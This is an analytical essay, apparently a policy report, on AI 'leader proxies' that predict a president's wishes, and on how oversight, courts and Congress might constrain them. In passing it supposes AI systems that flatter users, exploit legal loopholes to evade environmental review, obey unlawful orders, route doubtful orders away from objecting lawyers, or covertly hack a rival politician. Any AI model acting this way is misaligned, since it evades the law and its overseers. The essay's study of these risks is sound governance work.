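Reviewers of a leader proxy lack the main advantage that the hotline staff had. The programme officer knows a lot about manure tanks but nothing about the president's private opinions, so she can't tell whether a prediction of 18 is right. She can check whether the cited speech is real and relevant, and she can judge whether the application meets the criteria set by Congress. Human review is therefore much more likely to work if her job is to decide on the application rather than to check the prediction.

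Her incentives also affect whether she overrides a flag. Suppose her superiors would blame her ten times as much for overriding a correct flag as for accepting a wrong one. In the earlier example with 10,000 memos, 32 percent of flags were right. At that rate, her expected blame is 0.32 × 10, or 3.2, if she overrides a flag and 0.68 × 1, or 0.68, if she accepts it. She therefore accepts the flag although it is probably wrong, and would override it only if she thought its chance of being right was below 1 in 11, or about 9 percent.

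But if the farmer's story reaches the newspapers, the department can point out that the officer signed the letter. Niu calls this position a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for when a human takes the blame for a system she barely controls. Niu's example is the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), who filed a brief citing cases ChatGPT had invented. I don't think he fits the term very well, because he could have looked up the cases, while the programme officer has no similar way to check what the president thinks about manure tanks.

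A reviewer will tend to correct a model's errors when she has her own evidence, enough time, and no reason to fear overriding it. Without these conditions, her signature mostly gives the public someone to blame. Even with them, she will do better if she decides before she sees the model's score, because people who see a model's answer first tend to move towards it, as the study of crowdworkers' labels showed.

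### The Chancellor Trap

Niu argues that AI can take over the practical work of governing while rulers keep the formal right to decide. Niu starts with imperial China, where emperors depended on intermediaries because they couldn't read every report themselves.

In the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse. Some officials agreed. Others called it a deer, and he later had them prosecuted. After that, nobody dared to contradict him. Under the Tang, eunuchs who carried urgent military messages gradually gained the power to decide which reports the emperor saw first. The first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to keep power for himself, but the paperwork was too much for one person. Secretaries began attaching a suggested reply to each document, and emperors usually approved it.

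Niu compares these three cases to models that flatter users, retrieval software that selects what users read, and AI drafts that users sign with little checking. The comparison with the Ming secretaries fits a president who signs whatever the proxy drafts. It understates the problem with alignment checks, because the emperor at least received the document and the suggested reply. As in the deer story, an official who disputes a proxy's prediction may seem disloyal to the president.

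The analogy is weaker on motives because Zhao Gao wanted power, whereas a proxy may have no aims of its own. Whoever controls the proxy's corpus and settings is a closer equivalent. Scholar-officials wrote most of the histories Niu relies on, and they had their own reasons to blame eunuchs. These cases suggest how power could move to an intermediary, but not how often it does.

Niu then makes the testable claim that capable, digitised administrations make failures less visible without making them rarer. The data cover ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. The measure of visibility is whether the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports, recorded any incident in a country in a given year. The measure of digitisation is the country's score the previous year on a 0-to-1 United Nations index of online government services.

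| Outcome | Estimated effect of the online services score | Standard error | Countries | Country-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any recorded incident (linear model) | −1.004 | 0.498 | 10 | 80 |
| Any recorded incident (logit model) | −6.337 | 3.190 | 6 | 48 |
| Incidents per million people (logarithm) | −0.018 | 0.124 | 10 | 80 |

*Main results from Niu, comparing each country with itself over time.*

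In the linear model, a 0.1 rise in the online services score goes with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance that the database recorded any incident that year. The effect on the number of incidents per person is close to zero. Niu concludes that digitisation is associated with fewer failures becoming public, but not with a smaller scale of failure once they do.

The evidence for this is weak. The linear estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The logit estimate only just reaches that level, and it relies on six countries because the method drops any country that had incidents every year or never had one. The United Nations publishes its index every two years, so the 80 country-years contain only four or five published scores per country. Niu describes the third result as applying to places where incidents had become visible, but that result uses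 the same 80 country-years as the first, apparently including those with no incidents.

A more basic problem with the measure is that the database includes incidents involving private companies, so a crash in a self-driving car can count as much as a wrongly refused benefit. It isn't clear why better online government services would lead to fewer news reports of car crashes.

Niu accepts that the data can't distinguish a safer government from a quieter one, and cites two scandals as support. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system demanded repayments from welfare recipients, who struggled to challenge them. In the Netherlands, the tax authority chose which childcare benefit claims to check for fraud using an algorithm that treated nationality as a risk factor. Both countries scored very highly on digital government, and in both the harm grew for years before the authorities corrected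 it.

These cases show that serious errors can stay hidden for a long time in a highly digitised state. They can't show that digitisation usually hides errors, since we know about them only because they became scandals. A fair comparison would also include systems that caused no scandal because they worked well.

A government could test the claim more directly when it introduced a proxy. Independent officials would decide a random sample of cases from before and after the change again, without seeing the original results, and then count the errors. Suppose they found 50 wrongful refusals per 1,000 applications in both periods, while appeals fell from 20 per 1,000 to five. Errors would be just as common but less visible. If errors had fallen by the same proportion as appeals, the drop in appeals would be good news. Until someone runs such a test, Niu's warning is plausible but has little statistical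 support.

### What answerability would require

The refusal letter sent to the farmer should name the official who made the decision, and that official should have the legal power to make it. The official shouldn't be able to say that the system decided. If the official can't realistically disagree with the proxy, the letter should name the more senior official who made the proxy's scores binding.

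The letter also needs reasons that don't rest on the prediction alone. Federal agencies generally have to give brief grounds when they deny an application, and courts judge a decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time. One test is to delete every reference to the proxy and see whether the letter still justifies the result. The farmer's letter would have no reasons left, because her project ranked sixth on the criterion Congress chose. If the law lets the department consider the president's policy, the letter should cite the order that contains it, so that she can read the order and argue that it doesn't apply to her tank.

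Her lawyer would need a log of the case to find out what went wrong. Niu proposes that software record the passages it used, those it found but left out, and those it cut for length, with a standard code for each exclusion. Such a record would show the methane line and any speech in which the president praised dairy farmers. The log should also show whether the officer formed a view before seeing the score, and how long she spent on the file. If a passage is confidential, the lawyer could receive its date and subject while a judge reads the full text.

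The farmer also needs to be able to appeal to a person who can award the grant. That person should consider the application before seeing the score and shouldn't work for the people who run the proxy. The department would have to hold back some of the programme's money for appeals, or the farmer could win hers after all the money had gone to other applicants.

Appeals would still leave most of the errors uncorrected. Suppose a proxy wrongly refuses 950 applicants, a tenth of them appeal, and 80 percent of those appeals succeed. Appeals would then correct 76 refusals and leave 874 in place. The department would therefore have to check a random sample of unappealed refusals, and reopen similar cases when it found a pattern.

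None of this would make the president answer for the use of his name. To take on that responsibility, he could sign and publish a short list of the policies officials may apply on his behalf, and update it every few months. If the list included refusing farm grants that reduce methane, he could no longer deny having given the order. If it didn't, the programme officer would have no presidential policy to cite against the farmer. The list would cover far fewer subjects than a proxy can, because it would include only policies the president had adopted.

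## Presidential control, internal checks and proposed limits

A president who publishes a list of policies for officials to apply on his behalf assumes that they ought to follow him. The American Constitution gives "the executive Power" to "a President" and requires him to see that the laws are faithfully executed, but it doesn't specify how closely he may control the officials who do so. Under the unitary executive theory, all of that power belongs to the president, and officials use it as his assistants, so they must answer to him. Rozenshtein argues that no president could put this theory into practice because one person can't supervise millions of people, and that a leader proxy would remove this obstacle.

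### Whom the president can fire

Legal disputes over the theory have mostly concerned dismissals, because an official who can be fired for disobedience has a strong reason to obey. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court ruled that Woodrow Wilson could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent, although a statute required it. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor*, it let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, from dismissal except for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The court reasoned that the commissioners' work resembled that of a legislature or a court and involved no executive power. Congress later created many more agencies of this kind.

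The court later narrowed the exception. In 2010 it rejected a second layer of protection from removal within an agency, and in 2020 it rejected such protection for an agency's sole director. In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and the FTC's other remaining Democrat, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. ABA Journal describes the firings as part of a wider campaign to replace perceived liberals at independent agencies with loyalists.

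Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three. *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and that all of this is executive work, so the president can fire the commissioners at will.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) warns that similar protections at dozens of other agencies are now precarious. The majority left open the status of bodies such as the Tax Court, whether the president can directly fire "inferior officers", who work under a department head, and what happens to the job protections of ordinary civil servants. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, saw little in the majority's reasoning that would limit it to agency heads, and noted that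 the government's lawyer had not denied this at the hearing.

The Federal Reserve is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the court upheld the protections of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's distinct history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) calls the ruling narrow because it faulted the administration for not letting Lisa Cook argue her case before Trump fired her. According to Texas Standard, the vote was five to four, and Cook can stay in office until the lower courts resolve the dispute.

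### The democratic case for a proxy

Roberts supports presidential control mainly because it shows voters whom to blame. He quotes James Madison's "chain of dependence", in which officials of every rank depend on the president, and the president depends on the public. Alexander Hamilton warned that when several people share executive power, they accuse one another and nobody can tell who was at fault.

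Dismissal is a clumsy way to maintain this chain. The president finds out what an official did only after she has done it, and firing her achieves little if she never knew what he wanted. A proxy could tell her what he wanted before she acted. Rozenshtein builds the argument from the court's statements that the whole nation elects only the president and vice president. If that entitles the president to oversee every law, then a system applying his preferences to millions of decisions would be the height of democratic accountability. Rozenshtein considers the premise weak and the conclusion absurd, but thinks the conclusion follows from the premise.

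Supporters can also point out that officials who ignore the president aren't necessarily neutral. Roberts cites an article in which Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices, argued that insulating agencies from the president tends to increase Congress's influence over them. In a separate opinion agreeing with the result, Justice Neil Gorsuch describes how William Humphrey, the FTC commissioner for whom *Humphrey's Executor* is named, got his job. Humphrey was a former congressman and party loyalist with close ties to lumber companies that the commission had investigated. Voters can't remove such an official at an election, as they can a president.

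This argument works better for a president's actual decisions than for predictions of them. Voters can judge a president's choice to fire or keep a commissioner. But if a proxy refuses a dairy farmer's grant without the president's knowledge, the officials involved can all blame one another, which is what Hamilton feared. *Slaughter* lets the president dismiss officials, but a prediction of his wishes is not an order, and statutes still bind him.

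### What officials can stop

The opposing argument is that the officials a proxy would bring into line are themselves a check on the president, because they know their subjects, have their own legal duties, raise objections and work slowly. O'Keefe and colleagues list four ways AI could weaken this check. They mostly have in mind AI agents that replace officials, so some of their points apply less to a proxy that leaves the officials in place.

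They expect less resistance to unlawful orders. A human official has reasons to refuse one: the law protects her from punishment for refusing, a later administration could prosecute her for obeying, and she has a conscience. An AI agent has none of these reasons unless someone builds them in. An official whose memos go through a proxy can still refuse, but routing software could steer a doubtful order away from the lawyer most likely to object, and a file of low scores would help the White House identify the people who disagree with it.

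They also expect fewer leaks. The public learned about the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up. Engineers will design government AI to keep secrets, so it won't leak to reporters. Officials using a proxy could still leak, and the proxy's logs might be better evidence than someone's memory of a conversation. But there could be less to leak, because if officials were already adjusting their drafts to suit the proxy's score, nobody in the White House would have to give an improper order.

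Their next concern is speed, because a court can block a government action only if someone has time to ask it to. Suppose a change in asylum rules normally takes six weeks to pass through five offices. During that time, a state government or a charity may hear about it and prepare a lawsuit. If a proxy cleared the change in an afternoon, the state or charity could sue only after the deportations had started, and damages from the federal government are hard to get.

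Their last concern is that an AI agent could act for the government without revealing it, for example by hacking a rival politician. A proxy that only scores memos can't carry out such an attack, but it can obscure which official made a decision.

These changes would not require Congress to repeal any laws. Whistleblower protections would remain in force, but fewer people would see something worth reporting.

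Gorsuch, writing about dismissals rather than AI, warns that a company the White House dislikes might survive one agency's investigation, but not if it also faced an FTC rule against its business practices, a workplace safety case and a prosecution for a new financial crime. At present, someone would have to coordinate such a campaign, and some of the people involved might refuse to take part or disclose it. A proxy that had learned of the president's hostility from his posts could treat the company unfavorably at every agency without anyone planning it.

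Friction also stops lawful orders, which weakens it as a safeguard. Suppose a White House issues 1,000 orders, of which 10 are unlawful. If general slowness stops half of the unlawful orders and a tenth of the lawful ones, 5 unlawful and 99 lawful orders fail. That is worthwhile only if an unlawful order does about 20 times as much harm as losing a lawful one. Suppose instead that lawyers with secure jobs review the orders and stop the same 5 unlawful ones but only 10 lawful ones. Their review is worthwhile even if an unlawful order does only about twice as much harm as losing a lawful one.

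O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether AI could improve government without removing useful friction. One answer, based on these invented figures, is that a government could use a proxy to cut delays caused by not knowing the president's policy, while keeping legal review, written dissent and the right to refuse.

### Voters, permits and unelected officials

An election settles fewer questions than the democratic argument for a proxy requires. Suppose five voters care equally about gas, taxes and farm aid. Three of them each agree with a candidate on two issues, and each disagrees with him on a different one. The other two disagree with him on everything. He wins by three votes to two, yet on each issue, three of the five voters disagree with him. The election also does not settle specific decisions, such as whether a gas company should fill in a marsh.

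The leader's decisions are still legitimate, because voters chose him to decide and can remove him if they dislike the results. But a proxy that predicts his view of the marsh can't be said to pass on the voters' view.

Unelected officials also need a justification for their authority, and expertise provides only part of it. A hydrologist can estimate how many farms will flood if the company fills in the marsh, but she can't determine from her training how many flooded farms are acceptable in return for more gas. She has a better claim to make that decision if Congress assigned it to her office, set the criteria, and required her to hear objections and give reasons that a court can review. Because Congress is elected, her authority then also comes from an election, though less directly.

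Where Congress has left a choice of values open, a policy the president has adopted has a stronger democratic claim than her personal preference. A proxy that helped her find that policy would be easy to defend, but one that overrode Congress's criteria or invented a policy where she had none would be much harder to defend.

### Putting the law above the leader's wishes

One proposed limit is law-following AI, which would refuse to break the law even if the president wanted it to. In a leader proxy, one part of the system would predict what the president wants, another would assess whether it is legal, and the legal assessment would override the prediction.

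The humanities grants show how hard this would be. An accurate proxy in April 2025 would probably have predicted that Trump wanted to end the DEI grants. A law-following system would also have had to identify ending them for their viewpoints as unconstitutional, a year before Judge McMahon ruled that way and while the government maintained the opposite. Someone has to decide whose reading of the law the system uses. Accepting the Justice Department's opinions would let the president's own lawyers set his limits, while relying on the model's interpretation would give the company that trained it a large say. Rozenshtein also notes that nobody has yet worked out how to teach a model what following the law means.

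O'Keefe (2026), who helped develop the idea of law-following AI, accepts in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that the law also has gaps. Clever systems will be good at finding loopholes, and using a loophole is legal by definition. If a statute required a full environmental review only for projects over ten acres, a proxy could suggest splitting the gas company's 40 acres into eight projects of five acres each. O'Keefe concludes that government AI also needs something like good character, which Congress can't define in a statute but might be able to judge in a particular system.

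A related proposal, from Nay and Daily (2022) in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Humans through Public Policy*, is that AI in general should learn people's values from public policy. Laws, regulations and precedents combine the preferences of many citizens, and governments produce them in huge quantities. A developer who applied this idea to a model of the president would train it on enacted policy instead of the president's speeches. The training data would then change when Congress passed a law or an agency finished a regulation, but not when the president posted on social media.

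Nay and Daily built a system that estimates each day which pending bills matter to each listed American company, whether those bills would help or hurt it, and how likely they are to pass. They tested it by simulating bets on the companies it predicted would gain or lose from each party's bills, then comparing the returns with the market's expectations about the 2016 election. This is a clever test of whether a model can connect bills with businesses, but it doesn't show whether a model can judge if a permit is lawful.

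They call this ability "comprehension", meaning that the model handles new examples of a familiar task. They reserve "understanding" for a model that could, for example, apply the European Union's data protection law correctly after training only on earlier law. A government assistant would need understanding in this sense whenever Congress changed a statute. Language models have improved a great deal since 2022, so they may now be closer to it.

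Even with a model that understood every statute, the law would often leave the official a choice. Nay and Daily acknowledge that public policy omits many important values and that democratic policymaking is imperfect. Executive orders are also policy, so a president could still steer the system, but he would have to sign and publish an order to do it.

### Approval by Congress

O'Keefe's main proposal is for Congress to approve powerful government AI systems before agencies use them, much as the Senate confirms senior officials. He argues that if one system can do the work of a whole department, its design matters at least as much as the choice of department head.

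Congress would list "Protected Use Cases", such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments within the country. It would ban AI in these areas by default, with civil and criminal penalties for officials and suppliers who wilfully broke the ban. To use an AI system in one of these areas, the president would send Congress a description of the model, its safeguards, its test results, who could operate it and what changes they could make. Congress would negotiate and then pass an ordinary law allowing that system. The ban would still apply to all other systems.

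Agencies could develop and test systems without approval, and Congress would exempt some low-risk kinds of AI in advance. A new congressional office, which O'Keefe calls CAIRO, would examine each proposal and have separate staff for the majority and minority parties.

Most uses of a leader proxy would probably fall outside this scheme. O'Keefe wants to leave the work of many agencies alone, so a proxy that checked farm grants or wetlands permits wouldn't need approval unless Congress added such tools to the list. He would also exempt "narrow" AI, and a supplier might argue that a model that only scores memos is narrow. A proxy's corpus also grows every day, so Congress would have to decide which additions and changes of weight counted as routine, since an aide can reverse a recommendation by changing the weight given to social media posts.

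The greatest obstacle to a ban is passing it. A president who wanted a proxy could veto the ban, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. Gorsuch describes the same problem with the powers that Congress has already given to agencies, since a simple majority can grant them but it may take a supermajority to get them back. Once a ban was in force, though, deadlock in Congress would favor its supporters by keeping the proxy turned off, but it would keep useful systems turned off too. O'Keefe takes this objection seriously, but thinks that automating the executive branch without stronger oversight would be disastrous.

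A president might also argue that Congress can't regulate how he communicates his wishes to subordinates. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules on agency procedure. A ban aimed at the president's own instructions would be a harder case.

Congress could require commissions like the FTC to have a minimum number of members present before acting, or to get the approval of a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party. After *Slaughter*, a president could fire the minority members, but if too few members were left, the agency couldn't act. Even if a proxy could predict the president's view of a proposed rule, he would still need commissioners willing to vote for it. The Congressional Research Service warns that such requirements could slow agencies or paralyse them.

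### Inspectors and audits

Rozenshtein suggests an independent inspector general for AI, with technical staff and clearance to examine classified systems, but warns that inspectors can become too close to the agencies they oversee. O'Keefe and colleagues ask how such an office could see enough of the executive branch while staying independent of the president, given the court's view of his power. *Slaughter* makes that independence harder to secure, because if courts decided that the inspector exercised executive power, the president could fire her for an unwelcome report.

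Existing internal oversight has a similar weakness. AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025) summarises budget office instructions that require agencies to appoint a chief AI officer and manage the risks of high-impact AI, but that officer works for the administration that wants the proxy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, is better placed to criticise the president, but it relies on agencies to hand over their records.

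Audits are good at finding a proxy that works badly or that someone has secretly changed. They are less useful against the danger that worries Rozenshtein most, that the president will be left with nobody who disagrees with him. A proxy that is accurate, keeps complete logs and was not secretly built to serve someone else could pass every test and still have this effect.

### Proxies that only advise

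The simplest limit is to let officials consult the proxy but never require them to, and to rule out routing and automatic decisions. The Treasury employee who only wants to know the policy would still get most of the benefit.

Officials can treat a model's scores as advice only if they can ignore them without risking their jobs. Gorsuch notes that in 2026 the government moved to exempt tens of thousands of additional positions from the usual civil service protections, on the grounds that they influence policy. An official in one of those positions may treat a score of 20 as an order, even if the rules call it advice. Besides keeping scores private, the government could bar managers from using them in appraisals or dismissals. A White House memo could establish these protections, but a later memo could remove them. To make them last, Congress would have to pass a statute, and the president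 could veto the bill.

### Federal rules on neutral AI

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets out two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, for the language models that agencies buy. That December, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance to agencies on applying them, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies.

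A clearly labelled model of the president's views would probably comply with the order's requirement of ideological neutrality. The order tells developers not to build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, and an official who asks such a model what the president would think is asking for a partisan judgment. A supplier would violate the order by quietly training a general assistant on the president's opinions and selling it as neutral.

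Truth-seeking is a harder requirement for a proxy to meet. If the president has claimed that marshes do nothing to prevent floods, a proxy can truthfully report that he would reject a memo about flood risk. But if it tells an official that a particular marsh has no effect on flooding, it repeats his mistake as fact. A builder could reduce this risk by making the proxy attribute every opinion to the president and by sending factual questions to another system.

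Enforcement may miss the parts of a proxy that matter most. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that suppliers must measure and disclose political bias in their models. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A supplier could honestly report that its general model was balanced, and an agency could then add the president's speeches and an instruction to answer as he would. Crowell & Moring's list of exclusions also mentions free, open-source licences, so a proxy built on a freely available model might escape the rules altogether.

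A neutral underlying model would still help, because a model's own leanings tend to fill the gaps where the president has said nothing. But the administration that wants the proxy also decides what counts as neutral. If suppliers adjusted their models to satisfy the administration, those models might move towards the president's views on subjects such as DEI before anyone had given them any of the president's speeches. Independent testers could check for this by comparing a model's answers, before and after the adjustment, to questions that don't mention the president.
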